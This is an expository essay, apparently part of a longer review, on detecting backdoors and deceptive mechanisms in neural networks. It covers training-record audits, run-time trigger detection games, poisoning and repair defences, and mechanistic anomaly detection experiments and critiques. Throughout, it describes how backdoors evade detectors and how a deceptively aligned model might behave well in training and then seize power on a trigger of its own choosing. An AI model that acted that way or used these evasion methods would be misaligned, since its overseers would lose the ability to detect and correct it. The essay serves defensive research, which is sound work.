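Researchers have already watched some mechanisms appear during training. One is the induction head, a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, induction heads appear together in a sudden transition that causes a visible bump in the graph of training error. Researchers found fairly strong evidence of this in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

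The training error does not always show such a change. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right. Course notes from the Bau Lab explain this as a competition between a memorising mechanism that forms quickly and a general one that forms slowly. The training error stays flat while this happens, so an auditor who had saved only that error would miss the change, but could study it with the intermediate weights.

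The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Embryology of AI* describes work by the research group Timaeus that detects such transitions in models with 7 billion parameters. The episode presents similar monitoring as a possible way to catch mistakes such as one in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4, when developers accidentally left out a safety dataset and the model learned to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic found that problem by testing the model's behaviour. Comparing the intended datasets with those actually used would also have revealed it, without any analysis of the weights.

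*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* argues that mechanisms should be easier to understand if researchers follow them from the start of training, when the network's behaviour is simpler. It also cites obfuscation and backdoors as reasons to do this. But induction heads and grokking involve abilities that help on many inputs, and researchers knew roughly what to look for. A mechanism that affects one input in a billion might cause no visible transition, and its traces would be mixed with millions of unrelated changes to the weights.

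### Would a short summary be enough?

Storing the weights from every training step takes a lot of space. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a network with a trillion weights takes two terabytes, so saving a copy after each of a million steps would take two million terabytes. Saving only every thousandth copy would reduce this to 2,000 terabytes, but an auditor would have to rerun up to 999 steps to recover a copy in between.

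In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes a question from Eric Neyman of ARC about whether a short digest could replace the full record of training. The record consists of the training data and random choices, and is much longer than the trained network. Some properties of the network may be easy to compute only with the record, even though the network alone determines them. Neyman asks whether one can always efficiently compute from the record a digest, about as long as the network, that makes those properties easy to compute.

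Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample in which "training" means raising a number b to the power x and keeping the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. In a small case with N = 33, b = 2 and x = 47, the "trained network" is 29, the remainder when 2⁴⁷ is divided by 33. An auditor might later want the remainder for 5⁴⁷.

The answer depends only on the network. When powers of 2 are divided by 33, the remainders repeat every ten steps, and among the first ten powers only 2⁷ leaves 29, so the exponent must end in 7. The remainders for powers of 5 also repeat every ten steps, so 5⁴⁷ leaves the same remainder as 5⁷, which is 14. For large numbers, though, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the remainder. An auditor who already has the exponent, x, can compute the power of 5 directly.

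The auditor can also replace the exponent 47 with a short digest, 7, which is its remainder after division by 20. The 20 comes from the primes 3 and 11, since (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. For any base that shares no factor with 33, adding 20 to the exponent leaves the remainder after division by 33 unchanged. Dividing 2⁷ = 128 by 33 therefore leaves 29, and dividing 5⁷ = 78,125 by 33 leaves 14, as before.

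But computing that digest requires knowing the number 20, and finding the corresponding number for a large N is as hard as factoring N. With two primes of 1,024 bits each, x would have about a million bits and the digest about 2,000 bits. Without factoring N, nobody knows how to efficiently compute this digest or another short one that works as well.

Aaronson calls b a generator, a number whose powers produce every remainder that shares no factor with N. No such b exists when N is the product of two different odd primes. For N = 33 there are 20 such remainders, and the powers of 2 produce only 10 of them. The example still works if the powers of b take as long as possible to repeat, as the powers of 2 do when N = 33.

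An auditor who knew before training that the question would be about 5 could record the answer, 14. The difficulty is with questions that people think of after training, and an audit for unexpected behaviour will involve many of those.

No one has to withhold a secret in this example, because someone can pick N without knowing its factors. But a quantum computer could factor N, so Geoffroy Couteau proposed a different example in the comments on Aaronson's post. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Aaronson objected that someone would have to know a key and refuse to reveal it, and asked why the training process wouldn't have access to the key's history. One possible answer is that the developer trained on a web page written by a stranger who kept the key.

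Neither example is a proof or resembles gradient training, but both matter for ARC's plan, which calls for advice roughly as long as the weights. If no advice of that length can adequately summarize some training processes, ARC will need a reason to believe that gradient training is different. Otherwise auditors may have to keep much more of the training record.

### Certifying the random choices

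A supplier's training record is useful only if the auditor can trust it. In the planting theorems, the supplier tampers only with the random first-layer weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoors stay undetectable even if the supplier reveals all the random numbers, so the auditor needs to know where the numbers came from.

The client can settle this by supplying the random numbers, or the supplier can prove that it drew them correctly. A group of servers can also generate them jointly. Suppose two servers choose the strings 0110 and 1011. Each publishes a sealed commitment to its string, and then both reveal their strings. The result has a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. With any number of servers, the result is random if at least one of them chose at random, because no server can change its string after seeing the others.

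Certification is especially valuable against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which can escape even an auditor with unlimited computing power. It stops the supplier from having a secret way to produce pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but honest networks still contain such pairs. An auditor with the complete training record of an honest network could still be unable to find one, so a question about a network can be hard even when nothing is hidden from the auditor. ARC's plan may not need to find these pairs, because it aims to record what a model has learned, and efficient training would not find them either.

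### Checking the rest of the run

A supplier could also tamper with the data or with later steps. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), which looks for backdoors by running the same training more than once, cites attacks that change the order of the training examples. An auditor may therefore need to check the order as well as the examples.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a way to check a whole training run without repeating all of it. They designed it mainly to let researchers verify each other's claims. At each step, the software records short fingerprints of the data, the weights and the other numbers that the training method keeps. A chain of digital signatures links the records, so changing an old one breaks the chain. The software also reruns randomly chosen steps and checks that the results match.

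The software makes a fingerprint of the weights by combining them into a smaller set of numbers with a fixed formula. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves those numbers the same must alter many weights at once, which makes such a change easier to catch when the software reruns a step. In tests on a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Cryptographic proofs of every step would give stronger assurance, but Liu and Sharma consider them too slow. One such method takes up to a second per step for a network with only 10 million parameters.

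Random checks are less likely to catch a supplier who alters only a few steps. If the software reruns 1 per cent of steps, a supplier who alters 500 of them escapes these checks less than 1 per cent of the time, while one who alters a single step escapes 99 per cent of the time. The practical version also runs partly on the supplier's computers, and its security depends on the assumption that the supplier cannot forge or modify an obfuscated program there.

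The auditor must have the starting weights, but having them doesn't show that they were chosen honestly, so this system still needs certified random choices. The auditor also needs an agreed procedure to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification works when a client buys only computing power. It is much harder when the client also relies on the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the network.

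### A complete record is not an explanation

Even with a perfectly verified record, an auditor may not know what the network will do. In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats. An auditor could use a training record to confirm that those pictures were in the training set, but not to tell whether someone had added them as an attack.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of small models, would be a huge milestone. Until ARC fully understands a non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, the claim that the training record contains enough information is little evidence that anyone can use that information.

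Christiano also does not expect people to be able to read the explanations. An auditor of a chess program would use the estimator to find how likely the program was to win from a given position. The estimate should be lower in games where the program was not trying to win, but the estimator would not directly report the lack of effort.

The approach could work on small examples and still require too much computation for large networks. Christiano says that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. The computation needed to follow a network through training, find structure at each stage and update the advice would therefore have to scale as well as the training does.

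## Can a suspicious input be caught when the hidden structure cannot be found?

A suspicious input can sometimes be caught, because a defender who checks inputs while a network is in use only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives, not find every trigger in advance. With unlimited computing power, the defender can do this if the tampering affects few enough inputs and the attacker could not choose the trigger. Efficient defences exist for some simple kinds of function but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for every program. None of these theorems covers a trigger that a trained model picks out by its own reasoning, and experiments with methods meant for that case have had mixed results.

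### The order of moves

In the run-time game of Christiano and colleagues, an attacker who knows the defender's method first chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function f. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses an altered function f\* that differs from f on x\* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, with equal probability, and has to say which. Both functions output 0 or 1 and must belong to a class that the defender knows, such as one-hidden-layer networks of a certain size. The defender can read the whole function and run it on random inputs.

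The attacker must commit to f before seeing the trigger x\*. Suppose the class consists of functions on 20-bit strings that output 1 for exactly one string. If f is chosen first, it will almost always output 0 on x\*, so the attacker has to make f\* output 1 there. The defender can then flag every input that gives a 1, with a false alarm only about once in a million inputs. If the attacker saw x\* first, they could choose an f that outputs 1 on x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random string. The defender could then only guess whether they had been given f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, because either way the function would output 1 on one random string and almost certainly output 0 on the given input.

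### Distilling and voting

The defender can catch the trigger by predicting what f would have output. It trains a new function on random inputs labelled by whichever function it received, a step called distillation, and repeats this several times with different random inputs. If most of the new functions disagree with the received one on the suspicious input, the defender flags that input.

Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and each fresh function learns from 100,000 samples. On average, those samples contain only 0.1 inputs on which f and f\* disagree. About 90 per cent of the fresh functions therefore learn entirely from labels that f would also have given, so they cannot learn the alteration. With ten million samples each, the average would rise to ten disagreements, and many of the functions might learn the altered behaviour.

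There must still be enough samples for the fresh functions to learn what f does. The number needed depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label with every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

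For the best prediction methods, the probability of error on a random new input is at most about the VC dimension divided by the number of samples. If the VC dimension is 100, that bound is one in 1,000 here. The proof by Christiano and colleagues then shows that with 101 votes, the defender's error rate is below 0.5 per cent, whichever function it received.

In general, the defender's lowest possible error rate is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, and fails otherwise. For example, the class of all tables of 1,000 bits has a VC dimension of 1,000, and changing one entry affects one input in 1,000, so ε is 1/1,000. If the bits are random, the defender cannot detect the change, because the other 999 entries give no clue to the original value.

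The defender can do almost as well without training copies by picking random functions from the class, with a strong preference for those close to the received one.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. If an efficient method can learn the class, the defender can use it instead and so defend efficiently. This defence requires the attacker's ε to be below a limit that shrinks as a fixed power of the problem's size.

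A class can also be easy to defend because its functions are irregular. Christiano and colleagues consider a large collection of random functions that can't be learned efficiently from examples, because a function's value on one input gives no useful information about its values on others. But the attacker can't find an f\* close to f, because any two functions in the collection disagree on about half of all inputs. Their proof gives every program access to a shared random function, and they conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work.

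For circuits of moderate size, which can run any efficient program, they prove that efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof compares three obfuscated programs:

- The original computes pseudorandom bits from a secret key.
- The second uses a "punctured" key, which works on every input except x\*, and stores the correct bit for x\*.
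- The third is the altered program, which is the same as the second but stores the opposite bit.

The first two programs behave identically, so no efficient test can tell them apart once they are obfuscated. The correct bit for x\* looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so no efficient test can tell the second program from the third either. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

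Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches an endpoint, which gives the output. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, the inputs are uniformly random bits, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. A random input reaches any given endpoint that is 20 or more checks deep with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so fewer than one input in 1,000 requires 20 or more checks.

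f and f\* give different outputs on the trigger. They also disagree on every other input that gives the same results as the trigger on all the tests the two trees apply to it. These inputs make up 2⁻⁴⁰ of the total if the trees apply 40 different tests between them, and more than ε if they apply fewer, so the trees must apply at least 40. Because the trigger is random, f almost certainly applies fewer than 20 of these, so f\* must apply more than 20. The defender can run the received tree once on an input, count the tests, and flag the input if there are 20 or more.

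This takes no longer than evaluating the tree and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computed its output. They don't know of an efficient method for learning these trees from random examples alone.

### What this means for one hidden layer

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. A network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units has 5,100 weights and biases. With unlimited computing time, a defender could therefore catch a random trigger if the alteration affected far fewer than one input in 5,100.

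It is less clear whether an efficient defender can catch a suspicious input. The attacker chooses the input distribution, so the argument that learnable networks can be defended requires an efficient method that learns every network in the class from any input distribution. Under their assumptions, the hardness results for one-hidden-layer networks rule out such a method. If the inputs are Gaussian and the original network's weight vectors point in clearly different directions, efficient learning is possible, and distilling and voting should also be efficient when the alteration is rare enough. The efficient method that learns these networks from chosen queries doesn't help here, because an exact copy of an altered network has the same trigger.

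But networks that are hard to learn may still be easy to defend. Suppose a wave network, which hides a secret direction, outputs 1 where the wave is positive and 0 elsewhere. In 100 dimensions, at frequency 20, turning the direction just enough to change the output on a typical trigger also changes it on roughly 2 per cent of other inputs. If ε, the largest fraction of inputs on which the attacker may change the output, is one in 1,000, an attacker who can only turn the direction will exceed that limit for most triggers.

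An attacker who can use any one-hidden-layer network could instead add a hidden unit whose weights point towards the trigger. A typical trigger in 100 dimensions has length 10, so its projection onto that direction is also 10. A bias of −9 would keep the new unit off for all but about one in 10¹⁹ random inputs. The defender can calculate that rate from the unit's weights and bias and flag any input that switches the unit on, much as the defender of a decision tree counts questions.

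A cleverer attacker can avoid such conspicuous parts. Christiano and colleagues describe an example that Thomas Read found among logical formulas. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The altered one also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the altered formula has a part that switches on only when all those bits are 1, which almost never happens with a random input. But Read wrote it so that every step receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for rare combinations at individual steps would find none, and might have to rewrite the formula before this search could work. The planted cosine network is similar in one respect. Its key reverses the sign of every hidden unit's value, but each new value is within that unit's normal range.

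The impossibility proof doesn't settle the question for one hidden layer either, because nobody has shown that such a shallow network can run an obfuscated program. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues left open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size. Such circuits can compute a one-hidden-layer network on binary inputs, so an efficient defence for all of them would also cover those networks. A proof that no such defence exists might not apply to one-hidden-layer networks, because it could depend on circuits that they cannot compute.

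### Triggers installed through training data

Some attackers can't edit the weights and can only tamper with the training data. They add examples of the trigger with the labels they want, along with ordinary examples, so that the network learns the rule that separates the two. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover that rule by running the same training procedure on them. The procedure has already learned the rule from the attacker's examples, so it can learn it again from the defender's, and the result can serve as a detector.

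So an attacker can't use labels alone to install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made recovering the rule a learning-with-rounding problem, both stayed at chance.

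The defender needs examples of the trigger from the same distribution the attacker used, and may have none until an attack has succeeded. The theorem also excludes attackers who choose the starting weights or edit the weights after training, so it doesn't apply to the structures planted in random first layers.

### Repair without detection

A defender can sometimes remove a trigger's effect without detecting the trigger, by averaging the network's outputs over slightly perturbed copies of the input. This works only if the network is right about most inputs near the original.

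*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker who knows which input to target can corrupt the network's output on all nearby inputs. In 100 dimensions, for instance, an attacker could give the wrong label to every point within distance 2 of a typical Gaussian input. If the perturbations have a length of about 1, nearly all perturbed copies of that input will also get the wrong label. Yet fewer than one random input in 10⁶⁰ falls within that distance, so the network's measured accuracy would not change.

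Their own method queries the network far from the suspicious input. They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15 per cent of its inputs. Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 37 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 71, and asks the program for 37 + 71 and 58 − 71, which are 8 and 87 modulo 100. Adding those gives the right answer, 95, without asking the program for 37 + 58. Any of the three steps could go wrong, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

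The same idea works on a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. When they are close to a linear function, the defender can work out the answer for one input from the model's answers at several random points. These points are related to each other, but each one alone looks like an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average will probably answer it correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for linear functions and polynomials. They can also repair a whole model when the correct answers are close to certain functions of bits, including functions that depend on only a few bits and functions computed by shallow decision trees.

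The defender can check everything these repairs assume about the model, and the repairs don't need access to its weights. They work even when the person trying to exploit the backdoor chooses the input, which the game of Christiano and colleagues forbids. But the defender has to know the general form of the correct answers. That is plausible for some numerical predictions, but nobody knows a comparable form for correct chatbot answers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real systems.

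### When the model's own reasoning picks the trigger

Deceptive alignment doesn't fit the game. Its trigger is any input that the model classifies as coming from after training, so the trigger is neither random nor chosen by an outside attacker.

The condition on ε would probably hold in this case, as ARC argues, since training would remove any frequent misbehaviour. But distilling and voting also requires the fresh functions to be right on the trigger. In the earlier example they are wrong on one random input in 1,000, so a random trigger is unlikely to be among their mistakes, but a trigger that results from careful reasoning might be the sort of input they get wrong. The fresh functions could also develop the same deceptive reasoning, since they are trained in a similar way, and would then vote for the bad behaviour.

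The check on decision trees depends on a random trigger too. Suppose f includes a rare safety exception 40 questions deep, and f\* is the same tree without it. On an input the exception covers, f\* gives the wrong output after only a few questions, so the defender sees nothing unusual. A random trigger would almost never be such an input, but a model could find one directly by reasoning.

ARC suggests replacing the random trigger with other restrictions on the attacker. For example, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences than for learning-based ones, because a defence that could find the part of a model that detects the end of training might still work when the trigger isn't random. They have few examples of such defences.

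### Looking for an unusual mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to build this kind of defence for large models. It aims to detect at run time when a network produces its output by a different mechanism from its usual one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with an AI system that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Usually the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because someone will tamper with the cameras. A detector should notice the difference even though the prediction is the same.

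Whether an input is an anomaly in this sense depends on how the model processes it, not on how unusual the input is. The notes *MAD Agenda* describe a model that misbehaves when a billion-sided die lands on 1. A 1 is as ordinary as any other roll, but it would activate a part of the model that is otherwise inactive.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers as an example of a difference in mechanism that may be very hard to detect. To test a number n, the program picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n, and checks whether the remainder after division by n is a. Every prime passes. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every choice of a. The program follows the same steps for 561 as for a prime, so a detector would need some other way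 to recognise that 561 passed for a different reason.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers test detectors on models to which they have added a second mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a question mentioned one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned another. The detectors learned the models' normal processing from easy questions with names from the first group. They were then tested on whether they could flag the faulty processing on harder questions with new names from both groups. A typical detector measured how far a model's internal values were from their average on those easy questions, relative to their usual spread.

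Results varied widely by task, and no detector worked well across all models and tasks. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, it was 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. The city population task also had an unintended imbalance between its easy and hard questions.

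Earlier tests used only two names, Alice and Bob. Detectors generally did worse when Johnston and colleagues added more names, which suggests that they had earlier succeeded partly by recognising an unfamiliar name rather than by detecting a faulty way of reasoning.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that uses the model's losses rather than its internal values. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles the new input in the usual way, the losses should rise and fall together. If they don't, the method flags the input.

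One paper argues that a hidden mechanism must rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour, since otherwise the model would perform worse and somebody would notice. On image models, the paper's method averaged 0.93 on a standard effectiveness rating across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was above 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, even when the attacker had disguised the model's internal values.

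This is the strongest experimental evidence that a detector can recognise a trigger without knowing its form. But all the language-model backdoors were planted deliberately, and a naturally formed one might share more of the components that the model uses for ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits (2026)* warns that if backdoors inserted during a language model's initial training work through those same components, methods that look for unusual internal values will miss them.

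Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would raise too many false alarms if triggers were very rare. Suppose the scores of normal and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal inputs, it would catch about 90 per cent of triggers. If one input in a million were a trigger, it would then raise more than 50,000 false alarms for each trigger it caught. With a threshold strict enough to flag only one normal input in a million, it would catch about 3 per cent of triggers.

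### Which anomalies matter?

Matolcsi's criticism of ARC's plans for anomaly detection also centres on false alarms. He imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and an AI system that saves the diamond by building its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that never came up in the trusted examples. Matolcsi can't see how a detector could accept this and still flag camera tampering. He suspects the detector would raise an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, whereas his former colleagues expected false alarms only in much stranger situations. He adds that nobody can settle the disagreement without an actual algorithm to discuss.

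ARC proposed that tampering could be detected because it is fragile. If someone cancels half the actions of an AI system honestly guarding the diamond, the diamond may disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If someone cancels half the actions of a system that is tampering with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A detector could look for contradictions like this.

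Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several gaps. An AI system that hired people to do the tampering might leave no contradiction, because cancelling the hiring would cancel all the tampering. An honest system could also look guilty if the robber was tampering with the cameras, because cancelling half of the system's defensive actions would leave some cameras showing the truth and others not.

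He also doubts that deceptive alignment would count as an anomaly. A model that behaves well during training to gain power later, and then seizes power when it can, has the same motive throughout. A detector that defines "the usual reason" broadly would miss the seizure of power, and narrowing the definition would make it flag too much harmless behaviour.

ARC has also considered an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and want to know when a faster one would give a different answer. This version makes it clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes detection much easier. He gives the example of a fast chess program and a slow one that searches every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the fast program's internal values to steps in the exhaustive search.

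In ARC's June 2026 overview, Mike Winer writes that nobody has stated mechanistic anomaly detection as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. He thinks the approach would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, and some of his colleagues remain optimistic. But he can't explain how it would work, and he doubts that anyone else at ARC can. He lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.
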